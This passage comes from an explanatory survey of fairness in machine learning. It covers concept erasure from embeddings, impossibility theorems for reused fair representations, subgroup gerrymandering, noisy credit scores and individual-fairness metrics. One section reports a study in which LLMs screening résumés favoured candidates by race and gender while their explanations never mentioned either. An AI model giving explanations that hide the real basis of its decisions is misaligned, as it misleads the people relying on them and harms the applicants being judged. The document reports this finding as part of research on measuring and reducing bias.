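Another method for medical embeddings, post-hoc orthogonalization, uses regression to estimate how each number in the embedding depends on A, then subtracts the estimated effect. With two groups, this shifts every embedding in one group by the same amount so that the group averages match. It increased conditional leakage in all three models tested on the X-rays. The neural auditor's AUC within diagnoses rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO, from 0.814 to 0.880 for DINOv2, and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP.

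The table of average scores above shows how this can happen. Much of the difference between patients with and without tubes is due to the pneumothorax. Subtracting the whole difference from every patient with a tube moves them away from patients without tubes who have the same diagnosis, which makes the two groups distinguishable.

#### What carries over to protected groups

The attributes in these experiments are stand-ins for protected ones. Whether a patient has a chest tube is sensitive health information, but it isn't a protected characteristic like race or sex, and most of the CelebA traits aren't sensitive. The study is also about privacy, so it measures what someone could learn about a patient rather than whom a lender or employer would select.

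The algebra applies to any two groups with different base rates, so erasing race or sex from embeddings would create the same conflict. The leakage or loss of accuracy could be quite different, though. The effects on the X-rays were large partly because the base rates differed by 77 percentage points, compared with about 20 points between men and women in the Adult data.

### Trying to erase nonlinear information

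A stronger eraser would make Z independent of A, so neural auditors would also fail to recover A. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described this as still largely unsolved and warned that nonlinear edits may damage unrelated information.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested several earlier methods on BERT embeddings of tweets and short biographies. They trained several kinds of nonlinear auditor and reported the accuracy of the best one. Even with the best earlier method, that accuracy was 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own eraser, Obliviator, minimises a kernel measure of dependence that, like MMD, is zero only when Z and A are independent. It works in many small steps, and after each one it makes task-relevant information easier to preserve in the next. It brought the auditors' accuracy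 close to chance.

The loss of task accuracy from erasure depended on the pretrained model. On the biographies, where the task was to predict a person's profession while hiding their gender, the loss was much smaller with embeddings from DeepSeek's language model than with BERT's, provided that the eraser could use the profession labels. Some of the loss with BERT therefore came from how that model mixed gender and profession rather than from a real-world link between them. The loss was larger when the training sample exaggerated the link between the attribute and the task.

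Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, further reduced the loss of useful information with an approach close to the variational fair autoencoder. Their decoder reconstructs the original embedding from Z and A, and a penalty discourages dependence between the two. On BERT's embeddings of the biographies, gender accuracy was about 56%, close to chance, while a classifier still identified the right profession out of 28 about 74% of the time. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy with Obliviator was 61% when it used profession labels and 56% when it didn't. On Llama's embeddings, the new method kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but gender accuracy was about 63%.

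Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction together with exact independence would hide A from every auditor and keep as much other information as possible. But training on a finite sample doesn't guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that everything else in the embedding is independent of A, which fails if men and women differ in how often they work in each profession. In a simulation, small departures from this assumption did little harm. The researchers say that erasure doesn't guarantee fairness and that incomplete erasure can create false confidence.

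Even if Z were fully independent of the group, it would still reveal group membership within each outcome whenever base rates differ and Z remains useful, as He and colleagues prove. They recommend nonlinear erasure within each outcome for owners who need to stop neural auditors, but they do not provide a method for it.

### Editing language models that screen job applicants

Erasers can also change a model's decisions while it runs. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. They showed each model the same real résumés with names and pronouns that suggested different races and genders.

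When the prompt was short and simple, instructions not to discriminate kept the average gaps in interview rates small. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points. The gaps consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. None of the models' explanations that were checked mentioned race or gender, even when changing the name reversed the decision.

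The researchers then edited four models with publicly available weights. Their method works on activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next.

1. Using invented decision scenarios, find the average activation for each of two groups, such as Black and white people.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
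3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two averages along u.
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace each activation v with v − (v·u − b)u, so that everyone sits at the midpoint. Do this for both race and gender, at every layer and every position in the text.

This resembles linear erasure but lacks its guarantee. The scaling in step 2 means that the direction u is generally not parallel to the difference between the averages, and u also comes from different text. Fitting LEACE would require a label for every position in the text, and these labels are often unavailable.

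The table shows interview rates when the prompt described the technology company Meta, averaged over four different instructions against discrimination.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% |

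The edit reduced every racial gap to less than one point. The largest average gender gap in this setting, Mistral's, fell from 6.8 to 2.4 points. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of the alumni group of one of four colleges, two historically Black and two mostly white. Deleting names would not have removed this clue. Mistral's average gap was 7.6 points in favour of graduates of the Black colleges before the edit, and about 1 point in favour of the others afterwards.

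Some gaps were larger than the averages suggest. With one of the four instructions, the edited Gemma-3 12B still selected 55.9% of women and 50.5% of men for interviews. With another, it favoured graduates of the mostly white colleges by 4.5 points. Each of the gender rates is based on only about 220 decisions, so chance probably accounts for part of these gaps.

The edit also changed how many candidates the models selected for interviews. Mistral's gap closed because it selected fewer Black candidates, while Gemma-3 12B selected more candidates of both races, and its overall selection rate rose from 53% to 67%. The four models' scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

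An employer who uses a commercial model through its provider usually can't make such an edit, because they don't have access to the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks found similar gaps in commercial models but edited only the four open models. The résumés also had no record of who would have done the job well, so we can't tell from equal interview rates whether the edited models chose equally good candidates from each group.

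## What happens when the representation is reused

Zemel and colleagues promised that an impartial party could clean the data once and any vendor could then use the result safely. The experiments so far mostly tested encoders on people from the same dataset as the training data, and often on the same outcome. A real vendor has its own applicants and may want to predict a different outcome. *Impossibility results for fair representations*, by Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, proves that no useful representation can be safe for every such reuse.

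### When the applicants change

Their result on demographic parity covers any representation that lets a vendor approve some people and reject others. For every such rule, there is a population on which the gap between the groups reaches 100 percentage points. The proof constructs one:

1. Because the rule does not treat everyone alike, it must approve somebody in one group and reject somebody in the other.
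2. Take a population in which half the applicants are like the person it approves and half are like the person it rejects.
3. The rule then approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

Only an encoder that maps everybody to the same value avoids this. (If the encoder assigns values partly at random, as LFR does with sampled prototypes, the worst gap is smaller.)

Parity can also fail when the population changes in a much less extreme way. Suppose Z is either 0 or 1, and half of each group has Z = 1 in the population used to train the encoder. Z is then independent of A, and a bank that approves everyone with Z = 1 satisfies parity. The bank then advertises a starter loan on campuses where most students belong to group 1. This brings in 1,500 more applicants from that group, all with Z = 0.

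| | Group 0 approved | Group 1 approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training population | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0 points |
| After the campaign | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 2,500 (20%) | 30 points |

The ratio of the approval rates has fallen from 1 to 0.4, although the encoder and the bank's rule haven't changed. The bank can restore parity only by ignoring Z. If it approves people with Z = 1 with probability p and people with Z = 0 with probability q, the gap in approval rates is 0.3 × |p − q|, which is zero only when p = q.

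Parity can fail if there is a change in which members of a group apply, but not merely because the relative size of the groups changes. Parity compares the groups' approval rates, and each rate is calculated within its own group. If half of the 2,500 applicants from group 1 had Z = 1, their approval rate would still be 50%. Lechner and colleagues blur this distinction with an example in which the training data contain 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a bank branch has 80 and 37 applicants, a difference that doesn't threaten parity by itself.

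If the change is limited, so is the damage. Write s₀ and s₁ for the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of Z in each group. Then, for any classifier,

new gap ≤ old gap + s₀ + s₁

In the example this gives 0 + 0 + 0.3, which matches the gap that appeared. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derive limits of this kind for demographic parity and equalized odds. They illustrate the problem with income classifiers trained on US states' census data from 2014. When reused in 2018, such a classifier can be both less accurate and further from parity. A data owner could extend a guarantee this way only by knowing in advance how far each vendor's applicants might differ from the training population.

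### Two outcomes in one population

Now suppose the population stays the same, but two vendors want to predict different outcomes. Lechner and colleagues prove that if the groups' base rates differ for at least one outcome, no representation can do both of the following:

- allow perfect predictions of both outcomes
- guarantee that every classifier satisfies equalized odds for both outcomes

The conflict arises because each vendor could use the other's perfect classifier. For example, one vendor might be a lender who wants to know who would repay, and the other a car insurer who wants to know who would avoid an accident. Each group has 100 people.

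| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, no accident | 30 | 20 |
| Would repay, accident | 30 | 20 |
| Would not repay, no accident | 8 | 12 |
| Would not repay, accident | 32 | 48 |

If the lender used the insurer's classifier, it would approve 50% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. But if the insurer used the lender's classifier, it would accept 30 of the 38 safe drivers in group 0 (79%) and only 20 of the 32 in group 1 (62.5%).

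Equalized odds can hold in both directions only if the four rows have the same proportions in both groups, which makes the base rates equal for both outcomes. The published theorem overlooks one further exception. If one outcome is the opposite of the other, such as repaying and defaulting, Z can satisfy both conditions by revealing only that outcome.

The theorem concerns perfect prediction, which is rarely possible with real data, and it doesn't establish how much unfairness must remain when predictions are less accurate. It is therefore compatible with the smaller gaps that Madras and colleagues found on ten new medical outcomes, since those were improvements rather than guarantees.

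### What the vendor wants

How much protection a representation must give depends on who will use it. Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of user. The last column applies their definitions to a Z that reveals both outcomes in the lender and insurer example, with equalized odds as the standard.

| User | Aim | What the representation must ensure | Z in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | discriminate against a group | every possible classifier is fair | fails for the insurer |
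| Accuracy-driven | make as few errors as possible | every most accurate classifier is fair | succeeds for both |
| Fairness-driven | be fair and reasonably accurate | at least one classifier is both | succeeds for both |

The accuracy-driven insurer is harmless here because a classifier that makes no errors satisfies equalized odds. The same insurer would fail demographic parity, because 38% of group 0 and 32% of group 1 are safe drivers. Even under equalized odds, the protection depends on the vendor finding the most accurate classifier, and a vendor that trains on a small sample may not find it.

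As with deleting single features, removing information from Z never helps a malicious vendor, but it can make an accuracy-driven vendor's decisions more or less fair and can take away a fairness-driven vendor's best option. A data owner therefore can't choose the right amount to remove without some idea of what kinds of vendors will use Z.

The bank with the starter loan did not intend to discriminate. Once the applicants changed, even a bank trying to be fair would have found no useful rule based on Z that satisfied parity.

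### What a fixed population allows

The case for reuse is stronger if the population does not change. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, consider a data owner who knows the population but not the outcomes that vendors will predict. They describe a representation with two numbers:

- α is the largest allowed total variation distance between the two groups in Z.
- β measures how poorly Z separates people with different outcomes. The total variation distance between people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0 must be at least 1 − β.

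If α and β are both small, the representation hides the group but separates the outcomes well. Shen and colleagues prove that seven measures of unfairness then stay small for every classifier, including the demographic parity gap and the differences in error rates that must be zero under equalized odds. Each measure is at most a constant times the larger of α and β, where the constant depends on the measure, the base rates and the group sizes. The measures stay small because qualified people occupy a nearly separate region of Z. The groups look alike across all of Z, so they must also look nearly alike within that region.

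The two numbers cannot both be zero when base rates differ. If two groups of equal size have base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and Z hides the group completely, then by Zhao and Gordon's theorem no classifier that uses Z can be more than 90% accurate. β must therefore be at least 0.2.

The owner also can't calculate β for an outcome nobody has named yet. The guarantee on error rates is weak for outcomes that Z predicts badly. Shen and colleagues reply that predictions for such outcomes would be too inaccurate for anyone to use. This seems optimistic, because organisations do act on inaccurate predictions, and a malicious vendor does not care about accuracy.

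They consider their work compatible with the impossibility results because it shows what is achievable when the population does not shift. Most other methods also assume a fixed population. Luo and colleagues, for example, state that their certificates remain valid when vendors choose new outcomes, but they leave changes in the features or the groups to future work.

The theorem on changing populations therefore refutes the broader promise of 2013, but not these methods themselves. Lechner and colleagues also doubt that the assumption of an unchanging population often holds in practice, since university applicants differ between programmes and years, and loan applicants differ between branches, dates and the sums requested.

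### Testing encoders on new outcomes

Even when the population stays the same, a reused representation often works poorly. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* that researchers usually evaluate an encoder on the same outcome it was trained to predict. On that test, an encoder that outputs only its own yes-or-no prediction can score as well as one that keeps far more information, although it is nearly useless to anyone who wants to predict a different outcome.

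One study trained five kinds of encoder, including *FARE*, on Californian census data and the Heritage Health data. It then fitted ordinary classifiers on the resulting representations to predict four new outcomes for each dataset. Some of these outcomes were closely related to the one used to train the encoders, but at least one in each dataset was almost unrelated to it.

All five did reasonably well on closely related outcomes and much worse on weakly related ones. On the Heritage Health data, some classifiers trained on the supposedly fair representations had larger demographic parity gaps than classifiers trained on the original features. It was possible to predict the new outcomes fairly, since *FARE* achieved a reasonable balance between accuracy and fairness when trained directly on each one.

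Training *FARE* to reconstruct the features rather than to predict one outcome considerably improved its results on weakly related outcomes but worsened them on closely related ones. Reconstruction helped two other encoders only slightly, and on some outcomes none of the versions was useful.

Another option is to give up the fixed encoder. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* describes a network that computes a new representation for each dataset without retraining. A vendor gives it example records with outcomes and group labels, and it then makes predictions for new people without their group labels. The network was originally trained on synthetic tables, with a randomly chosen column serving as the protected attribute each time. In tests on 132 tasks, it was fairer than comparable networks without such training, improving on the strongest of them by 32% to 75%, and it lost between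 2% and 11% in accuracy. It can adapt to new applicants, but it does not restrain a malicious vendor, because the vendor must supply the group labels and choose to protect them.

### When hiding the group can improve predictions

In medicine, equal rates matter less than accurate diagnoses for every group. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, ask whether fair representations can help with that goal. They divide an image into disease features, such as a skin lesion, and group features, such as the colour of the surrounding skin. They call an encoder effective if it removes group information that an ordinary model would have used, and harmless if it loses no information about the diagnosis. They prove that it can't be both when the training and test data follow the same distribution:

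1. An ideal ordinary model encodes the group features only if they help to predict the diagnosis beyond what the disease features show. So if the encoder is effective, they must help in the training data.
2. A fair representation can use only the disease features. So if the encoder is harmless, the group features must add nothing in the test data.
3. These two conclusions contradict each other if the distributions are the same.

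Real networks are not ideal in this sense. The networks that Achara and colleagues trained to recognise blond hair encoded gender even when the training data were roughly balanced. An encoder could remove such unused information without harm, but this would not make an ideal classifier more accurate.

Jones and colleagues trained 660 models on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina, covering eleven combinations of dataset and protected attribute. With unaltered data, training against an adversary never noticeably improved accuracy for either group and often reduced it. They then damaged one group's training data by corrupting its images, removing some of its cases or changing its labels, and tested the models on unaltered data. Adversarial training improved accuracy for the affected group only when the images were corrupted and the group was easy to identify from them. When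 the group was hard to identify, adversarial training made predictions substantially worse for both groups.

Groups vary greatly in how easy they are to identify. In Jones and Glocker (2025), *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, a network's AUC for predicting sex ranges from 0.642 on retinal photographs to 0.986 on one set of chest X-rays. As in the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, biased outcomes did more harm where the group was easy to identify. When Jones and Glocker relabelled a quarter of one group's ill patients as healthy, ordinary models became significantly less accurate only in datasets where the AUC for predicting the group was above 0.9. In those datasets, a fair encoder has a harmful shortcut to remove.

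Hiding the group may help if the training data contain a bias that will be absent in later use. A researcher can't tell from the data alone whether this is the case, just as they can't tell whether recorded base rates are wrong. Testing is also difficult, since a researcher with unbiased test data could train on them instead.

### Parity for a group but not for its subgroups

Vendors may also select people by a combination of attributes, even if the encoder hides each one separately. Dwork and colleagues warned that parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme case in which a population contains equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a rule accepts only Black men and white women. The rule accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but no Black women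 or white men.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | |

An encoder could produce the same pattern by setting Z = 1 for exactly the people this rule accepts. Z would then be independent of race and sex separately, so an auditor trying to predict either one from Z would do no better than chance. But a bank that approved only people with Z = 1 would reject every Black woman.

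The data owner can prevent this by treating race and sex together as one protected attribute with four values. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 subgroups, some of which may contain hardly anyone. Kearns and colleagues prove that checking a classifier for unfairness across many overlapping subgroups is computationally hard in the worst case, even when the subgroups are simply defined. Ordinary learning methods can still work well in practice. On US crime data with 18 protected attributes, Kearns and colleagues trained classifiers with approximately equal false positive rates across all the subgroups that a linear rule could define.

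That method constrains one classifier rather than a representation. *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (2019) attempts the same for encoders by reserving a separate part of Z for each protected attribute, so that a user can delete the parts for any combination of attributes. On simple artificial images, this nearly eliminated the demographic parity gap for one attribute with little loss of accuracy. On neighbourhood crime data and celebrity photographs, none of the encoders tested worked reliably for every subgroup.

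## How a neutral score picks the wrong people in one group

Under demographic parity, an organisation can select the wrong people from one group even when base rates are equal and the representation hides group membership completely. This can happen if a feature predicts the outcome differently in the two groups.

### An employer who looks for finance graduates

Dwork and colleagues imagine two cultures. One steers its most talented students towards finance and the rest towards engineering, while the other does the opposite. An employer who knows only the first culture looks for finance graduates in both.

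In an invented example, 9,000 applicants come from a majority and 1,000 from a minority, and half of each group is talented. In the majority, 80% of the talented applicants and 20% of the others studied finance. In the minority, these shares are reversed. Everyone who did not study finance studied engineering.

| | Majority | Minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, talented | 3,600 | 100 | 3,700 |
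| Finance, not talented | 900 | 400 | 1,300 |
| Engineering, talented | 900 | 400 | 1,300 |
| Engineering, not talented | 3,600 | 100 | 3,700 |

Let Z be the subject each person studied. Overall, 74% of finance graduates are talented, compared with 26% of engineers, so a learning algorithm given only Z will select finance graduates. It selects 4,500 people from the majority and 500 from the minority, half of each group.

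This representation does perfectly on every test of leakage so far. The total variation distance between the groups is zero, no auditor can do better than chance, and the ratio of the selection rates is 1. Yet 80% of the people selected from the minority are untalented, compared with 20% of those selected from the majority. The employer also turns away 400 of the minority's 500 talented applicants.

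The majority's selection rate is 60 percentage points higher than the minority's among talented people and 60 points lower among untalented people. Half of each group is talented, so these differences cancel and parity holds. Z has no leakage but high conditional leakage, because anyone who knows that an applicant is talented can guess the group from the subject with a balanced accuracy of 80%.

The rule classifies 80% of the majority and 20% of the minority correctly. If the employer instead selected finance graduates from the majority and engineers from the minority, it would classify 80% of each group correctly and still select half of each. Parity therefore does not reduce accuracy here. As Dwork and colleagues point out, the errors come from ignoring group membership.

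Recruiting more minority applicants wouldn't correct a group-blind rule, because the rule follows the pattern in the larger group. If the minority's share of applicants is s, the talented share of finance graduates is 0.8 − 0.6s, which stays above one half until the minority is as large as the majority. With a minority of 40%, 56% of finance graduates are talented, so the employer still selects finance graduates.

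### When a score predicts less well for one group

Complete reversals like this are probably rare. More often, a feature or score points in the right direction for both groups but is less accurate for one, a problem known as differential validity.

US credit scores are a well-measured case. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit records of 50 million consumers to data on mortgages and personal characteristics. They found that a widely used score's AUC for predicting default was 7% lower for minority mortgage applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income ones. In their model of how lenders approve mortgages, the standard deviation of the random error in scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

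A simple calculation gives an idea of what such noise does under parity. Suppose creditworthiness follows the same bell curve in both groups, and the upper half of each group is qualified. Each person's score is their creditworthiness plus random noise. The data owner converts the scores to ranks within each group, as in the repair by Feldman and colleagues, so that the ranks contain no information about the group. The bank then approves the top half of each. The unqualified share of the people it approves is

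½ − arctan(1/n) / π

where n is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of creditworthiness. If n is 0.5 in the majority, 15% of the approved people are unqualified. If it is 2.2 times as large in the minority, the figure there is 27%. (The starting value of 0.5 is invented, and only the ratio comes from the study.)

Blattner and Nelson tried a separate scoring model for each group, but this barely narrowed the gap in accuracy. Giving minority borrowers more weight in training didn't help much either. The problem lay mainly in the credit records. Minority and low-income applicants had fewer loans on file, shorter histories and fewer types of account, and these differences, together with past defaults, explained about half of the gap. An encoder can't restore information missing from the records. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making the scores equally precise would cut the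 disparities in approval rates by up to half. This estimate depends on their model, because nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage.

Medical records have similar gaps. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied how well a reported family history of colorectal cancer predicted the disease over ten years in 77,836 adults in the southeastern US, 69% of them Black. A reported family history multiplied the odds of the disease by 1.74 for White participants but by 0.98 for Black participants, so it had essentially no predictive value for the Black participants. This is probably because Black participants knew less about their relatives' illnesses. They were more likely to answer "don't know" and less likely to report a known case, although their own cancer rates were higher.

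A model that ignored race used a single multiplier of 1.26, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. It also underestimated Black participants' risk overall. When Zink and colleagues added race to the model, both on its own and in combination with family history, Black participants went from 66.1% to 74.4% of the half of people with the highest predicted risk.

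Most of that change was between the groups. Within the Black group, adding race raised the model's AUC only from 0.608 to 0.611, so it was hardly better at predicting which Black participants would develop cancer. A clinic that already screened equal shares of each group would have gained very little from the change. The study supports the mechanism in the finance example, but the effect on who is chosen within a group was tiny.

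### Too few examples from one group

A model may also select the wrong people in one group because it was trained on too few members of that group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argue that a bank may meet parity by accepting unqualified people from one group because it has little or no training data for that group. They give no measurements to support this.

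The size of the problem depends on how strong the pattern is. Suppose a yes-or-no feature weakly predicts talent in the minority, so that each minority member has a 55% chance of fitting the pattern. A model that may use A learns the pattern from minority examples alone. With 20 examples, there is about a 25% chance that fewer than half fit the pattern, in which case the model learns it backwards. With 100 examples, the chance is about 13%, and with 1,000 this almost never happens. In the finance example, each minority member has an 80% chance of fitting the pattern, so even a few dozen minority examples would be enough.

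Representative data would be enough only for a model that uses group membership. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in the first version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, note a tension in the common advice to collect representative data and also leave out the protected attribute. If the features predict the outcome in the same way in both groups, a model trained on a large enough sample of white men would in principle work for everyone. Representative data matter most when the groups differ, and a model then needs the attribute to make full use of the data.

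It is easy to find real datasets with few people from some groups, but harder to isolate the effect of that scarcity. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) predicted diabetes from the records of 477,558 patients, of whom only 2.1% were Asian and 1.6% Black. Leaving out ethnicity made the model underestimate risk in both groups. But even the models that included ethnicity gave these patients risk estimates that were too extreme, too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk. We would expect this from models that learned mostly from white patients, but other faults in the data could also have contributed.

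### Choosing weak candidates on purpose

Dwork and colleagues also describe a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a vendor deliberately selects unqualified members of a group so that their failures will justify excluding the group later. A less malicious vendor might get the same result by filling a quota with random members of the group while choosing carefully from everyone else. Most defaults would then come from that group, as in the earlier loan example where Z was pure noise for group 1.

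There is little direct evidence that organisations do this on purpose. The paper reports that certain firms, when auditors check how many minority candidates they interview, take less care to invite the best ones, but its only source is a private communication from Tal Zarsky. Intent would also be hard to prove, because an employer who knew about both cultures and wanted a bad record for the minority could use the same rule of selecting finance graduates, and could truthfully say that it ignores group and predicts talent better than the alternative.

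The evidence is better for the second step, in which a bad record leads to exclusion. Benson and Lepage (2025), in *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, studied the personnel records of a large US retailer. Managers who had bad experiences with their first Black hires went on to hire substantially fewer Black workers, and the effect lasted. Lepage (2024), in *Experience-Based Discrimination*, used a model and a laboratory labour market and found a reason why such effects last. Employers with too low an opinion of a group stop hiring from it and so learn nothing more about it, while those with too high an opinion keep hiring and discover their mistake.

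This could happen at the finance employer without any ill will. After a year, the employer would see that 80% of its minority hires had failed, compared with 20% of its majority hires, and might conclude that the minority lacks talent. Giving its model the protected attribute then could make things worse. The employer has never hired a minority engineer, so the only minority members in the training data would be finance graduates, most of them untalented.

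### Separate scores for each group

In the finance example, the employer needs a separate score for each group. Separate thresholds worked well in the experiments by Lipton and colleagues, but they can't help here because they don't change how the score ranks people, and that ranking is wrong. The group-specific feature weights in the prototype method would help only a little. They could make the encoder ignore minority applicants' subject of study, which would reduce the share of untalented people among those selected from 80% to 50%, but a positive weight can't reverse a feature's meaning.

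An encoder that takes A as an input can do better. It sets Z to 1 for majority finance graduates and minority engineers, and to 0 for everybody else. Half of each group has Z = 1, so Z is still independent of A, and in each group 80% of the people with Z = 1 are talented. Any vendor can use this Z with an ordinary group-blind rule. But the harmful representation is also independent of A, so if a data owner reports only that Z hides the group, the vendor can't tell which of the two it is getting.

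To build the better version, the owner needs outcomes for people from both groups and both subjects, including people past employers rejected. The owner also needs to know each new applicant's group. As the credit scores show, separate scores help only if the data contain a usable signal for each group.

### Equalized odds as a check and as a repair

Checking for equalized odds reveals the problem. The finance rule selects 80% of talented people in the majority but 20% in the minority, and it selects 20% of untalented people in the majority but 80% in the minority. The employer might never notice this, because it knows how its hires turned out but not whether the people it rejected were talented.

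Whether equalized odds can also repair the rule depends on what the rule may use. Suppose a group-blind employer selects finance graduates with probability p and engineers with probability q. It then selects these shares of talented people:

- majority: 0.8p + 0.2q
- minority: 0.2p + 0.8q

They are equal only if p = q, which means ignoring the subject and choosing at random. An encoder trained for equalized odds without access to A would likewise have to discard the only useful feature, which would protect the minority by making decisions about the majority much worse.

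Hardt and colleagues avoid this by adjusting a finished classifier with a rule that uses both its decision and the person's group. The adjustment can reverse decisions for everyone in one group or for a random share of its members. Here it would keep the finance rule for the majority and reverse it for the minority, giving 80% accuracy in both groups.

A noisy score can't be fixed this way, because the adjustment can only bring the better-served group down to the other group's level. Hardt and colleagues measured this loss on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, which predicted default less well for minority groups than for white people. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

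| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all races | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, Black people who would not have defaulted qualified much less often than white people who would not have defaulted. Hardt and colleagues see the profit a lender loses by correcting this as partly an advantage, because it moves the burden of poor prediction from the applicants to the lender, who can pay for better data. The argument is good where the lender controls the data, but weaker for people with thin credit files, because one lender can do little about a history that no other lender recorded.

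Hardt and colleagues also prove a limit on equalized odds and every other test that uses only the outcome, the group and the score. In one scenario, the best score uses the language people speak at home, which predicts repayment only because it reveals their group. In another, it uses their wealth, which directly determines whether they can repay. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second. They construct the two scenarios so that outcomes, groups and scores have exactly the same joint distribution, so no such test can tell them apart, and someone has to know what the features mean to do so.

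### A measure of who is similar to whom

The remedy that Dwork and colleagues themselves proposed is to write that knowledge down as a measure of similarity. For any two people x and y, a number d(x, y) states how different they are for the task at hand, from 0 for people who deserve the same treatment upwards. The classifier gives each person x a set of probabilities over the possible decisions, M(x). It must satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every pair:

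D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the total variation distance. With two possible decisions, the condition means that two people's chances of approval can't differ by more than the distance between them. Among the classifiers that satisfy it, the vendor may choose whichever it likes best, and a linear program can find it.

Suppose an expert defines the distance between two people in the finance example as the difference in their probability of being talented, given their subject and group. Majority finance graduates and minority engineers are both 80% likely to be talented, so the distance between them is 0. The employer must therefore give them the same chance, and the finance rule violates this by accepting the finance graduates and rejecting the engineers. The condition also applies to the deliberate selection of weak candidates, since it compares individuals within a group as well as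 between groups.

The scale of the distances matters too. If the expert sets the distance between people with an 80% and a 20% chance of talent at 0.6, their chances of selection can differ by at most 60 percentage points. The employer has to accept some of the weaker candidates and reject some of the stronger ones at random, so its accuracy can't exceed 68%. If the expert sets the distance at 1, the employer can select all the stronger candidates and reach 80% accuracy.

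#### When similar treatment also gives parity

Treating similar individuals similarly doesn't always produce equal selection rates. Dwork and colleagues prove exactly how far apart the rates can be, using the earthmover distance. Imagine moving group 0's distribution of people onto group 1's, where moving someone from x to y costs d(x, y). The earthmover distance, W, is the lowest possible average cost. For every classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition,

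demographic parity gap ≤ W

The proof takes three steps:

1. The cheapest plan pairs people in group 0 with people in group 1. The average distance within a pair is W. (A person may be shared among several partners.)
2. By the Lipschitz condition, the chances of approval within each pair differ by no more than the pair's distance.
3. Averaging over all the pairs gives the two groups' approval rates, which therefore differ by at most W.

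If d satisfies the usual rules for a distance and never exceeds 1, some permitted classifier has a gap of exactly W, so the limit can't be lowered.

With the expert's measure, W is 0 in the finance example, because each majority finance graduate can be paired with a minority engineer at distance 0, and the other two categories can be paired the same way. Every permitted rule then satisfies parity. In the first loan example, 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 would repay. Suppose the distance is 0 between people with the same outcome and 1 otherwise. Even the pairing with the smallest total distance matches a fifth of each group with people of the opposite outcome, so W is 0.2. A bank could treat everyone as the measure requires and still have a 20-point gap in approval rates between the groups.

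For such cases, Dwork and colleagues suggest requiring parity and relaxing the Lipschitz condition between groups while keeping it within each group. Their method probabilistically matches each minority member to the most similar majority members available and treats that person as it treats those matches. This still makes it hard for a vendor to meet parity by choosing the wrong people.

#### Who would supply the measure

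The usual objection is that nobody has such a measure. Dwork and colleagues call its availability one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, with the public free to debate and revise it. They note that lenders and colleges already use rough versions, such as credit scores and combinations of grades and test results. A later paper led by Hardt, one of those colleagues, gives the difficulty of finding a suitable measure as a reason to use recorded outcomes instead.

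The objection is especially strong for cases like the finance example. Dwork and colleagues think that machine learning could help measure similarity between two members of the same group, but that comparisons across groups may need human insight and knowledge of the field. The employer lacks this knowledge. If it wrote the measure itself, it would probably put all finance graduates at distance 0 from each other. The Lipschitz condition would then require the employer to treat them all alike, which is the mistake the condition was meant to prevent. An expert who understood both cultures could tell the employer directly to look for engineers in the minority.

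### Whether to use the protected attribute when deciding

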